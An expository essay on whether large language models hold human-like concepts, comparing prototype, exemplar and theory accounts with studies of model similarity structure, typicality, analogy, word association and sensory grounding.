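# Do large language models have human-like concepts? Evidence from how they learn concepts and how concepts are removed from them

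## What a concept is, and what the claim about the human mind says

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage will continue. Companies train them on enormous collections of human writing, and systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. Because people write with the concepts they think with, some researchers argue that a program that predicts writing well enough must have recovered some of those concepts. Others reply that it needs only the patterns among the words. The dispute is partly about language models and partly about what a concept is, which psychologists and philosophers were arguing over long before language models existed.

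In a now common form of the claim, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that a sufficiently powerful system that learns from language ends up "reverse engineering many of the conceptual and causal structures that support human" thought. Their case rests largely on vocabulary. Very few people could invent number words, yet almost everyone learns them, and every language has thousands of such abstractions that earlier speakers worked out. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a bolder argument in a 2023 interview quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*. He said that predicting the next piece of text well means understanding the reality that gave rise to it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer experimental support in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language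 prediction*, concluding that human-like conceptual representations can emerge "purely from language prediction".

### What psychologists mean by a concept

In most of cognitive science, a concept is a mental representation, something in a person's head that stands for a category or an idea and that the person can use in many different thoughts. Thinking that birds fly, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying. (Writers on the subject put concepts in capitals, so BIRD is the concept and "bird" is the word.) Someone who recognizes an unfamiliar animal on a fence as a bird can use BIRD to expect that it may fly off, and can add to the concept what she learns later, such as that birds have feathers. Some philosophers hold instead that concepts are abilities or abstract objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry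 *Concepts* (2005) describes the view that concepts are mental representations as the default in cognitive science, and researchers who look for concepts inside language models assume this view.

It helps to distinguish the representation of birds from the information it gives access to, such as feathers, nests, a bird's usual size, or a memory of one particular gull. Psychologists have mostly studied the information, asking what people use when they decide that something is a bird.

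The oldest account treats a concept as a definition, a list of conditions that everything under the concept meets and nothing else does. The stock example is BACHELOR, which breaks down into UNMARRIED and MAN. BIRD might be defined as "animal with a backbone and feathers", and deciding whether something is a bird would then mean checking each condition. A penguin meets these conditions as fully as a robin does, so the simplest prediction is that people will accept both equally fast and call them equally good birds. But people don't treat all members of a category alike. For example, they judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and are quicker to say that an apple is a fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such results do not contradict the definitional account, but the account does not explain them. Another problem is that there are few definitions people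 agree on.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people classify things by comparing them with a prototype. The prototype of BIRD is a set of properties that birds typically have, such as flying, singing and nesting in trees, none of which is required. A penguin has enough of these properties to count as a bird. If similarity is roughly the number of shared properties, then the more of them an animal has, the higher people should rate its typicality (how good an example of the category it is) and the faster and more accurately they should classify it. This typicality effect has proved robust. Prototypes are worse at explaining combinations of concepts. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, though they don't expect this of pets or fish in general, and everyone understands CHAIRS THAT WERE PURCHASED ON A WEDNESDAY even though it has no prototype.

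The exemplar account explains the same gradient without assuming that people store a summary of the category. People store a few examples and compare each new object with those. Robins seem like typical birds because most of the birds a person has stored look something like robins. The two accounts make different predictions about a new item that closely resembles an unusual example. On the exemplar account, someone who remembers a penguin should be quick to accept a razorbill, another upright black-and-white seabird, as a bird, even though it is far from the average bird. Remembering the penguin would not help someone who compares new items only with a prototype. An experimenter can test this by choosing which examples people see, then presenting new items that are equally far from the average but differ in how close they are to one of the examples.

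On the theory-based account, people also use what they know about causes. Someone who knows about flu, for example, knows that the virus causes the runny nose, not just that the two occur together. The account predicts that people will classify an animal by its origins rather than its looks when the two conflict. Frank Keil tested this in the 1980s with children, who reliably said that an animal born a skunk was still a skunk after it had come to look and behave like a cat. If they had compared the animal with prototypes, they would have called it a cat. A problem for the account is that if BIRD depends on a person's whole theory of birds, two people with different beliefs may hardly share the concept.

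Most psychologists now accept that people use prototypes, exemplars and theories, even for the same category, and that quick judgments draw on one kind of information and considered judgments on another. A minority conclude that "concept" doesn't name a single kind of thing and that science should stop using the term. If a language model's ratings rise and fall with human typicality ratings, the model matches people on the kind of information that a prototype holds. A separate experiment is needed to test whether it would also classify the skunk by its birth.

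### How a language model works

When a model is given the fragment "A penguin is a kind of", software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that may be thousands of entries long. The model doesn't receive the letters themselves. In Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), a podcast interview, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Chandra Sripada says this is why models had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry".

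The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, in a design that engineers call a transformer. Each token position keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from the list and adds to it. If *h* is the list at one position as it enters a layer, then in outline:

h′ = h + attention(h and the lists at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains several attention heads, and each head multiplies the list at every position by three tables of numbers to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update position *i*, the head multiplies *q* at *i* with *k* at each position *j* up to and including *i*, entry by entry, and sums the products to get a score for each *j*. It turns these scores into shares *a* that add up to 1, then adds the values in those proportions, Σ a(i,j)·v(j). At the final "of"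 in the example, a head might give "penguin" a large share and so bring information about penguins to the position where the model predicts the next word. The feed-forward block, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It expands the list, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry and compresses the result. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a good model gives "bird" a high probability.

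A language model's weights are billions or even trillions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same whatever text comes in. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular text. Researchers can alter either. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares editing the weights to very precise brain surgery, whereas editing an activation temporarily changes how one component responds to a given input. The concept BIRD could therefore exist in a model in two ways, as a pattern of activations while the model processes text about birds, and as a lasting capacity in the weights to produce that pattern, which remains even if the pattern is erased.

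Training begins with random weights. The model assigns probabilities to the next token of some real text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that came next slightly more probable. The algorithm reduces a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is 1.61 at *p* = 0.2 and 0.69 at *p* = 0.5. Training repeats this step trillions of times. Developers then add a smaller amount of training on sample answers and feedback, which shapes how the model behaves in conversation. Most of what the model has learned still comes from next-token prediction, and that objective does not refer to birds, categories or people.

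The training objective affects how a model behaves. *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It succeeded 97% of the time when the right answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in writing. We would not expect so large a gap from people who count.

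A model learns only from text that people produced and never observes a mind. Text is an uneven record of thinking, because writers leave out what every reader already knows and dwell on what is unusual. It also comes from millions of writers, so a regularity in it belongs to a population rather than to any one person. Some of the text is about minds. Textbooks report that people find robins more typical birds than penguins, and a model could reproduce this finding because it was in the training data. The term "reverse engineering" therefore slightly overstates what a model does, since it has access to what minds produce but not to the minds themselves. How much a model can recover about the mind this way depends on how many different kinds of mental machinery could produce the same text.

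### Three readings of the claim

The claim that language models reverse-engineer the human mind can mean that they make the same judgments as people, that they organise concepts in the same structure, or that they learn, use and lose concepts by the same processes. Models could make the same judgments without sharing the structure, or share the structure without sharing the processes, and testing each claim needs different experiments.

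On the least demanding reading, a model has human-like concepts if it makes the same judgments as people. It should rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, sort animals into the same groups as people and pick the same odd one out, and researchers can test this by comparing answers. An ambitious example is Centaur, a version of Meta's LLaMA model that Marcel Binz and his colleagues trained on 160 psychology experiments with over 10 million responses from more than 60,000 volunteers. The New York Times (2025) reported that Centaur predicted responses it had not seen in training. It also kept its strategy, as the volunteers had, when the researchers changed the story of a treasure hunt from a spaceship to a flying carpet. Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist, called prediction "a red herring" in this setting. Gary Lupyan, who later co-wrote the reverse-engineering argument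 above, told the newspaper that cognitive scientists are after understanding. Both have a point, since the team trained Centaur to imitate people's choices, and its success at this is little evidence of how it produces them.

Models without such special training raise the same problem. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe how GPT-3, an early model, did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard tests of whether someone can track another person's false belief, but its performance dropped sharply when another researcher made small changes to the test items. A psychological test is valid for people partly because of what psychologists already assume about how people solve it, and those assumptions need separate justification when the test is given to a transformer.

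If a model's concepts have the same structure as people's, ROBIN should lie close to SPARROW and far from TROUT in its activations, as it does in people's minds, and such relations should hold whatever the wording. Xu and colleagues tested the second condition with a reverse dictionary, in which the model receives a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to supply the word. They recorded the activations from which LLaMA3-70B produced its answers and measured how similar each concept was to every other. As they added worked examples to the prompt, the pattern of similarities became more stable. Its alignment with the pattern from 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24. The structure is therefore fairly stable, but testing whether it is also human-like requires comparing it with people's similarity ratings or brain recordings. Researchers can also search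 a model's activations for a particular concept, with tools such as probes (small classifiers that read a property off activations) and sparse autoencoders (second networks that split activations into simpler parts).

Finding a structure in a model does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing a word in block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might decode the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To show that the model uses the structure, a researcher has to change the activations and check whether the output changes as one would expect given the concept.

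The "same processes" reading is the strongest, and much of the excitement around the claim depends on it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) recounts a relevant distinction that Zenon Pylyshyn drew about four decades ago. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent only if they also compute it in the same way. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil get the same answer for 47 + 38, but only the child carries a 1 into the tens column. David Marr similarly distinguished three levels of analysis, which Ku and colleagues apply to language models: the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. The "same processes" reading requires a match in the steps, but none of the readings requires a match in the physical parts.

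Several kinds of study provide evidence about steps. Studies of learning can compare how many examples people and models need and which mistakes they make while learning. Models receive orders of magnitude more language than any person does, so the two start from very different conditions. Causal interventions, in which researchers deliberately change an activation or a weight, can show what a model relies on when it uses a concept. Attempts to remove a concept show what else disappears with it and how easily it returns, and researchers can compare those results with forgetting and brain damage in people.

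Sripada thinks that sufficiently peculiar behaviour can also reveal the processes behind it. Given a list of words, people remember the beginning and the end better than the middle, and recalling one word tends to bring back its neighbours, especially the next one. Language models show the same quirks, and since psychologists know some of the mechanisms behind them in people, he infers that similar mechanisms are at work in models. Sutton reports in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* that Sripada's colleague Richard Lewis has looked inside a transformer and found that the pattern in which it retrieves earlier words predicts how long readers' eyes rest on particular words, although no one trained the model to do that.

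Lappin's survey of research on language and reasoning, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), takes the opposite view, that models often perform impressively but tend to handle linguistic content differently from humans. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics who insist that matching behaviour doesn't justify any conclusion about the underlying algorithm, attributes the disagreement partly to how strongly each side expects different systems to converge on similar representations. The eye-movement result is better evidence than matching answers because it concerns an internal quantity, but it is still a correlation. The list-memory parallel seems weaker. A transformer has every word of a short list available in its input when it answers, whereas a person has to remember the words, so the two could produce the same curve for different reasons.

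## Do models group and compare things as people do?

Representational similarity analysis compares the similarities between items in a model with the similarities people see. Researchers make a table of how similar people find each pair of items, such as a robin and a penguin, make the same table from the model's representations, and correlate the two. They compare similarities because the model represents each item as a list of thousands of numbers, and no number in the list corresponds to anything in a person's head.

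### Comparing similarities

Suppose the items are a robin, a penguin and a trout, which make three pairs. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rate robin and penguin at 7, penguin and trout at 4 (both swim), and robin and trout at 1. For a model, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Say the model's cosines for the same pairs are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. The two scales differ, so researchers often compare ranks. People rank the pairs 1, 2, 3 and the model ranks them 1, 3, 2. Spearman's rank correlation is

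ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and *n* is the number of pairs. Here Σd² is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. If the model had put penguin and trout above robin and trout, ρ would have been 1, whatever the exact cosines. Real studies use far more pairs. A list of 1,854 objects, for example, has about 1.7 million. Even then a high score can come from coarse divisions. If people and a model both separate animals from tools, a great many pairs will agree even if the model has the birds in a muddle.

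A score is also hard to interpret without knowing the highest score a model could get. Suppose 100 people say which of the three animals is the odd one out, and 70 choose the trout while 30 choose the robin, because it is the only one that doesn't swim. A model that gives a single answer can match at most 70% of these choices. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and a score of 65% would be close to the best possible. For ratings, researchers often estimate the ceiling by splitting the raters into two random groups and correlating the groups' averages. The model in the example would choose the trout, since robin and penguin are its most similar pair, and would reach the ceiling. Yet its rank correlation was only 0.5, so how human-like a model looks depends on the measure.

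*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) found such a gap in real data. In the study, 211 students and several models rated 240 short sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. GPT-4's average ratings for each type of sentence correlated with people's at roughly 0.60 to 0.90. When the team compared the distances between individual sentences instead, the range was roughly 0.50 to 0.85, and for a small Llama model the correlation on sarcastic sentences was almost zero. Some drop is expected, because averaging hides disagreements about individual sentences. However, the paper gives the correlation between two halves of the human group as 0.95 to 1.00 in one passage and as 0.75 to 0.85 in another, so a score of 0.85 could mean that a model agrees with people as well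 as they agree with each other, or that it falls well short.

Bollepally and colleagues computed their distances from ratings, so their results concern patterns in a model's answers. To test whether the model's activations have a human-like structure, researchers must compute similarities from the activations themselves and choose which activations to use.

### Naming things from descriptions

Xu and colleagues studied models at the point where they are about to name something. Their reverse-dictionary prompts give one or more examples, each with a description, an arrow and the right word, and end with a new description and an arrow. The descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, named 79.5% of the objects correctly after one example and 89.5% after 24.

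A model could do this by remembering dictionary entries. When the researchers used newly written descriptions of the same objects, accuracy was still 83.0%, which suggests that memory for exact wording has a limited role. When they shuffled all the words in a description, accuracy was 77.5%, which shows that the model makes some use of sentence structure but can usually answer correctly without it. On a broader set of 21,402 concepts, including verbs and abstract nouns, it scored 71.6%.

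In another test, the researchers included the description that the model had to name among the worked examples, but paired it with a wrong label, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it gradually stopped copying and produced the right word. A model that simply looked up the label paired with each description would have kept copying. The same shift occurred when the wrong label was an ordinary word for another object, which suggests that the model was not merely noticing that all the other labels were words. LLaMA3-8B, a smaller version, performed less well, especially with meaningless labels.

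The team ran the reverse dictionary on 67 models and compared their similarity tables. Models that named more than 70% of the objects had very similar structures, while those that named less than 50% differed from one another. The closer a model's structure was to LLaMA3-70B's, the better it did at the reverse dictionary (a correlation of 0.87) and on a range of other language and reasoning tests (0.83). An earlier study, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023), reported a similar trend, with bigger and better models more closely resembling knowledge bases such as WikiData.

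Convergence of this kind is weaker evidence about people than comparisons with human judgments are. Many editors build and tidy a knowledge base, and no one person's concepts need be arranged like it. The 67 models learned from overlapping collections of text. Xu and colleagues also took the models' activations from the second-to-last layer at the arrow, just before the model outputs a word, so two models may be similar there only because they are about to output the same word.

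The researchers first used SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity rather than association. A bird and a nest, for instance, are closely associated but not similar. Similarities between LLaMA3-70B's internal representations of the words correlated with the human ratings at 0.776. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, reached 0.464. On a different set of ratings, which measure how related two words are, FastText did as well as LLaMA3-70B (about 0.75 for both). So the newer model is better at distinguishing similar things from things that merely go together, which counts against the idea that it has learned only which words occur near each other.

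The odd-one-out test was harder. People had chosen which of three pictured objects didn't belong, and the researchers compared the model's choices with theirs on more than 450,000 of these triplets. LLaMA3-70B agreed with people 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the noise ceiling, which the team estimated from how often people agree with one another, was 67.7%. The model's score was therefore a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling. An older set of vectors, which combines word embeddings with a dictionary's list of word senses, scored almost as high, at 49.7%. LLaMA3-70B failed most often when people had chosen by colour or texture.

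To test categorisation, Xu and colleagues averaged the vectors of each category's known members and assigned each left-out object to the category with the nearest average, much as the prototype account suggests. This gave the human label for 90.6% of objects, compared with 77.9% for FastText. A version that compares each object with individual members, as the exemplar account suggests, reached 87.5%. The prototype and exemplar results are too close to say much about which account describes the model better. The task was also easier than the one people face, because the team had excluded objects that belong to more than one category and categories with fewer than ten members.

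They also tested whether the model orders things within a category as people do. To rank animals by size, they subtracted the model's vector for an ant from its vector for a whale, the two extremes, and measured how far along this direction every other animal lay. They repeated the procedure for 52 combinations of category and feature, such as animals by danger. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.817, or 0.795 without the two extreme items. Ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at 0.954, so the model came fairly close to the level at which people agree with each other. It did worst at ordering clothes by age.

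### Categories and typicality

These results suggest that a large model has much of the human structure. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitised data from three classic 1970s experiments, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, in which people rated how well items fit their categories. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The team compared the ratings with more than 40 models, from 300 million to 72 billion weights, and with some older word embeddings.

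They first used k-means, a standard grouping method, to test whether the models' vectors fall into human categories by themselves. K-means starts with K centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They set K to the number of human categories and measured how well the groups matched those categories with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for identical ones. The score at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. Model size seemed to matter little, since BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, as high as models a hundred times larger.

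Choosing the best layer for each model somewhat inflates all of their scores. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the input embeddings, the vectors a model starts from before any layer has processed them. The text gives an average of about 0.45, but the appendix lists 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and less than 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B. The claim of broad agreement is more reliable for the deeper layers.

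Shani and colleagues then measured typicality. If a model's vectors reflect it, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. They computed the cosine between each item and the name of its category and correlated the results with the human ratings. For most models that predict the next word, the correlation was below 0.2. For Word2Vec, a word embedding method from 2013, it was 0.35 to 0.44. The layers that best separated categories tended to reflect typicality less well than the input embeddings did. The results were also weak when they translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. They concluded that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss the graded structure within them.

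I would put less weight on the typicality figures than on the grouping ones. On the prototype account, typicality depends on an item's properties, but the vector for the word "bird" may not be at the centre of the properties that birds usually have. People use "bird" and "robin" in different kinds of sentences, which could by itself move their vectors apart. The paper's table captions also describe the measure as the distance to the centre of a cluster, which is closer to the prototype idea but doesn't match the description in the main text.

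### Do models compress better than people?

The boldest claim in *From Tokens to Thoughts* is that models organise concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. Any grouping saves information by treating different items alike, and loses whatever distinguished them. Shani and colleagues add up the two costs in one score, where lower is better:

L = complexity + β · distortion

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

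distortion = (1/N) Σ ‖e_i − ē_c‖²

*N* is the number of items, n_c is the number in group *c*, e_i is the vector of item *i*, and ē_c is the average vector of group *c*. Distortion is therefore the average squared distance between an item's vector and the average vector of its group. The weight β sets how much distortion counts, and the researchers used β = 1.

If eight items are split into two groups of four, the complexity is 3 − (4·2 + 4·2)/8 = 1 bit, since log₂ 8 = 3 and log₂ 4 = 2. This is the information needed to specify which of the two equal groups an item belongs to. The complexity would be 0 with all eight items in one group and 3 with each item on its own. Complexity depends only on the sizes of the groups, so four birds and four tools have a complexity of 1 bit whether they are separated into birds and tools or each group has two of each. Only the distortion term differs between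 the sensible grouping and the mixed one.

The groups that k-means found in the models' vectors had a lower L than the human categories at every number of groups the team tried. But k-means works by reducing distortion, which is one of the two terms added to give L. Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with the robin at 1, the sparrow at 2, the penguin at 8 and the trout at 9. People put the three birds together and leave the trout on its own, which gives a distortion of 7.17 and a complexity of 0.81, so L is about 7.98. With two groups, k-means puts the penguin with the trout, which gives a distortion of 0.25 and a complexity of 1, so L is 1.25. The k-means grouping counts as far more efficient by this measure simply because L is calculated from the same distances that k-means used to form the groups.

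The human categories are also at a disadvantage because they are lists of words without vectors. Computing their distortion requires vectors from a model, and the paper does not specify which model. K-means ignores complexity and can produce an imperfect grouping, so it isn't certain to score better on L than the human categories, but it would be surprising if it often scored worse. A fairer test would score people's categories using distances based on their similarity judgments. It would also need a common scale, because doubling the length of every vector quadruples the distortion but leaves the complexity unchanged.

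Across 13 models, L had no significant correlation with scores on a widely used test of general knowledge. Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that the apparent inefficiency of human concepts supports flexibility. The result is equally consistent with L not measuring anything that matters much for performance.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both teams tested LLaMA 3 70B, so a difference in models can't explain their different results. In one study, the model's similarities correlate with human ratings at 0.776. In the other, its typicality correlations are about 0.15 for the input embeddings and close to zero at the layer that groups best. The most likely explanation is that the researchers extracted the concepts from different points in the model and gave it different inputs.

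Xu and colleagues gave the model a full description and often dozens of worked examples. By the arrow, attention has combined information from the whole description, which the model needs to produce the right word. Shani and colleagues used either the input embedding or the activations at the word itself in a bare sentence such as "This is a robin." A model that predicts the next word can use only the words so far, so at "robin" its only context is "This is a", and the next token is probably a full stop. Predicting that doesn't require information about how typical a bird the robin is. BERT reads the words on both sides and learned by filling in gaps, which may be part of why it did better despite its small size.

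The descriptions may also have made the grouping task easier. Dictionary definitions often name a wider category, such as "small songbird" for a robin, in which case the prompt contains part of the answer. The scores also aren't comparable. Xu and colleagues' method assigned each object to a category using the human labels of all the other objects, whereas k-means used no labels. The same set of vectors could therefore produce both a 90.6% success rate and an agreement of 0.55.

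On the feature scales, LLaMA3-70B ordered animals well by size or danger when the prompt asked for it. These orderings are gradations within a category, so the result is evidence against the idea that the studies differ because models get broad categories right but miss the gradations inside them. The most helpful next experiment would be to ask a model how typical the items from the 1970s typicality studies are, read its activations where it gives its answer, and compare them with the human ratings. Neither study includes this experiment.

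Even if that worked, it would be unclear what kind of concept it had revealed. A thinker is supposed to use the concept BIRD across many situations. If a structure appears only after a definition and two dozen examples, the model may have assembled it just for that task. People sometimes do this too, so it doesn't rule out human-like concepts, though Xu and colleagues themselves point out that models don't necessarily draw on these representations when they generate ordinary text.

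### Analogies and word associations

Researchers don't have to choose a layer if they compare what people and models produce. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compares six models' answers to 846 analogies, of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", with an existing collection of human answers. The researchers averaged the word vectors in each set of answers. Two random halves of the human answers had a cosine similarity of 0.898, which serves as the ceiling. The models' similarity to the human answers ranged from 0.781 to 0.825, reliably below the ceiling in every case.

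Not all the differences were errors. Given "diary is to person as biography is to what?", people tended to answer "author" and models "subject", and both are defensible. A separate group of 390 volunteers rated how well the answers preserved the relation. On average, they rated five of the six models higher than people, though by less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The models scored higher mostly because people gave many uncommon, weak answers. The most frequent answer made up 64% of human responses and 85% of model responses, and when the researchers compared only the most frequent answers, no model was significantly better than people. The models' answers were more uniform partly because the researchers ran the open models with a setting that excludes the least likely words.

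The parallelogram in the title comes from an old idea about analogies, which treats a relation as a direction in a space of concepts. The step from A to B can then be applied to C, so that D = B − A + C. With suitable word vectors, "queen" minus "king" plus "man" is close to "woman". Liu and colleagues found that volunteers gave higher ratings to answers that fit this pattern in GloVe, another set of older word embeddings. The same pattern in the activations of four of the models predicted the ratings much less well (standardised effects of 0.03 to 0.09, against 0.19 for GloVe). Models can apparently produce answers that fit the parallelogram without an obvious parallelogram in their activations. However, the researchers read the activations at individual words, so the doubts about where to look apply here too.

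Word association requires less deliberate thought. In the largest English collection, the Small World of Words, people see a cue word and give the first three words that come to mind. Researchers have since collected responses from models in the same way. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) explains how to turn the human and model responses into networks by linking each cue to its responses. Its human network has 24,308 words and 317,344 links.

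Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built word-association networks for cue words drawn from three psychological theories. Like the human network, the models' networks were "small worlds", in which neighbours tend to be linked to one another and a short path connects most pairs of words. Many networks have this property, including power grids, so it is weak evidence that the models associate words as people do. Fewer than half the words were common to the human and model networks, and people used a wider range of words even though they gave fewer responses in total. The human associations were also better at predicting separate ratings of the words, such as how pleasant or concrete they are. The three models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, are small or old by 2026 standards, and newer ones might do better.

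Other comparisons had similar results. In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) found only moderate overlap between models' and people's associations for emotionally charged words, and the models' answers were more predictable. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' associations were less diverse than people's and less closely related to how fast people recognise words.

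This lack of variety may come from comparing many people with one model, rather than from a difference between human and artificial concepts. The human norms pool answers from thousands of people who have led different lives, while the researchers sampled the model's answers many times from one set of weights. A single person who answered the same cue forty times might also show little variety. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need repeated answers from the same people, or answers from many models trained on different text.

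## Concepts that depend on the senses and feelings

Most people learn the concept LEMON by seeing and tasting lemons, and they learn GRIEF partly by feeling it. A model trained on text has been trained on descriptions of both, but it has never tasted a lemon or lost anyone, so many psychologists and philosophers doubt that it can have the same concepts. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese finds each unknown word defined by other unknown words. On this view, a language model is in that position with every language.

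People may escape the circle of defining words only by other words through embodied simulation. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) describes this hypothesis, in which understanding a description of an experience activates some of the same sensory and emotional representations as having the experience. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) cites studies in which understanding words produced quick, automatic activity in brain areas that handle particular senses or movements.

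The objection may be that text lacks information, in which case models should get things wrong about how lemons taste. Or it may be that the concept LEMON partly consists of re-running the experience of lemons, in which case a model that got every fact right would still lack the concept. Experiments that use questions and ratings can test only whether the information is missing.

### How much language carries

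The usual reply is that language contains a lot of sensory information. People write that lemons are sour and call paint "lemon yellow". *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with little or no sight responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. The reverse-dictionary results of Xu and colleagues, a different team, also support this reply.

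However, the evidence from blind people is mixed. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 experiment in which blind participants had much more trouble than sighted ones sorting animals by colour. Blind people can also touch and hear, so studies of them don't show what language alone can teach.

Yang and colleagues gave models 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. People answered 86% correctly, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69%. Claude scored lower than people on vision (60% against 85%) but slightly higher on hearing, touch, taste and smell (91.6% against 88%). The hardest visual questions, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation, test spatial reasoning as much as knowledge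 of how things look. The comparison is rough, since only seven students provided the human answers and the researchers had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to suggest questions. Even so, text seems to be enough to answer many questions about tastes and sounds.

### Rating words

Qihui Xu and colleagues asked for finer judgments, using two existing collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words on scales that don't mention a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience each thing through six senses (the usual five and interoception, the sense of the body's internal state) and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers collected ratings of about 4,400 words from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, all from 2023.

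GPT-4's average ratings for pleasantness correlated with people's at 0.93. The correlation was 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. People's ratings also differ from one another, so the researchers checked whether a model agreed with an individual person less well than two people agree with each other. For the seven scales that don't mention a sense, they found no sign that the model agreed less well in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

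The size of the sensory gap varied between models. When the researchers compared the distances between words, the two OpenAI models' agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the other scales, but 0.21 lower for actions. For Google's two models, agreement was more than 0.2 lower for both. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared models with people on thirteen kinds of word rating and also found the least agreement on the sensory ones.

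People reported how much they themselves experienced things through the senses, while the models estimated how much people in general do. The researchers asked the models about "human beings" because ChatGPT, when asked about its own experience, kept answering that it had no body. A model can make these estimates well if its training text includes enough about what people feel, so high scores are good evidence that the information is in text but poor evidence that the model does anything like simulation.

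### Listing what comes to mind

A rating scale also names the sense or feeling being rated. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested what models mention without a scale. It used 293 abstract nouns from an earlier experiment in which people had listed the properties, situations or associations that came to mind. Each of 21 models listed four properties per noun, ten times. Another model then sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, internal states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations. For GRIEF, "feeling empty" would presumably count as an internal state and "sorrow" as a verbal association.

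All the models gave many more verbal associations than people did, and mentioned far fewer internal states and emotions. They included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which were among the leading models in early 2026.

To calculate the study's main score, the researchers first worked out what share of the answers for each noun fell into each category. For each of the four categories, they then correlated the model's shares with people's across all the nouns, and they averaged the results. If a model's answers mentioned emotions exactly half as often as people's did for every noun, the correlation for emotions would still be perfect. A low score means that the model's answers mention emotions for different nouns than people's do. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.375, whereas the researchers estimate that two groups of people would score 0.974.

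Larger models were not reliably closer to people. Qwen3 8B, a small model, scored 0.373, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.264. Gemma 3 27B came last with 0.196, below the 4B version's 0.270.

The experiment's design may explain some of the gap. The models received English translations of the original German nouns, whereas the ceiling of 0.974 assumes two groups with the same words and the same coders. The model that sorted the answers agreed with a human expert on 67% of them, while the coders in the original experiment agreed with each other on 77%. But when the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand, the average score changed by only 0.014. A second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, didn't need a translated list, and its result was similar. The best model scored 0.36 in the paper's full table (0.33 in its main text), compared with 0.91 for people.

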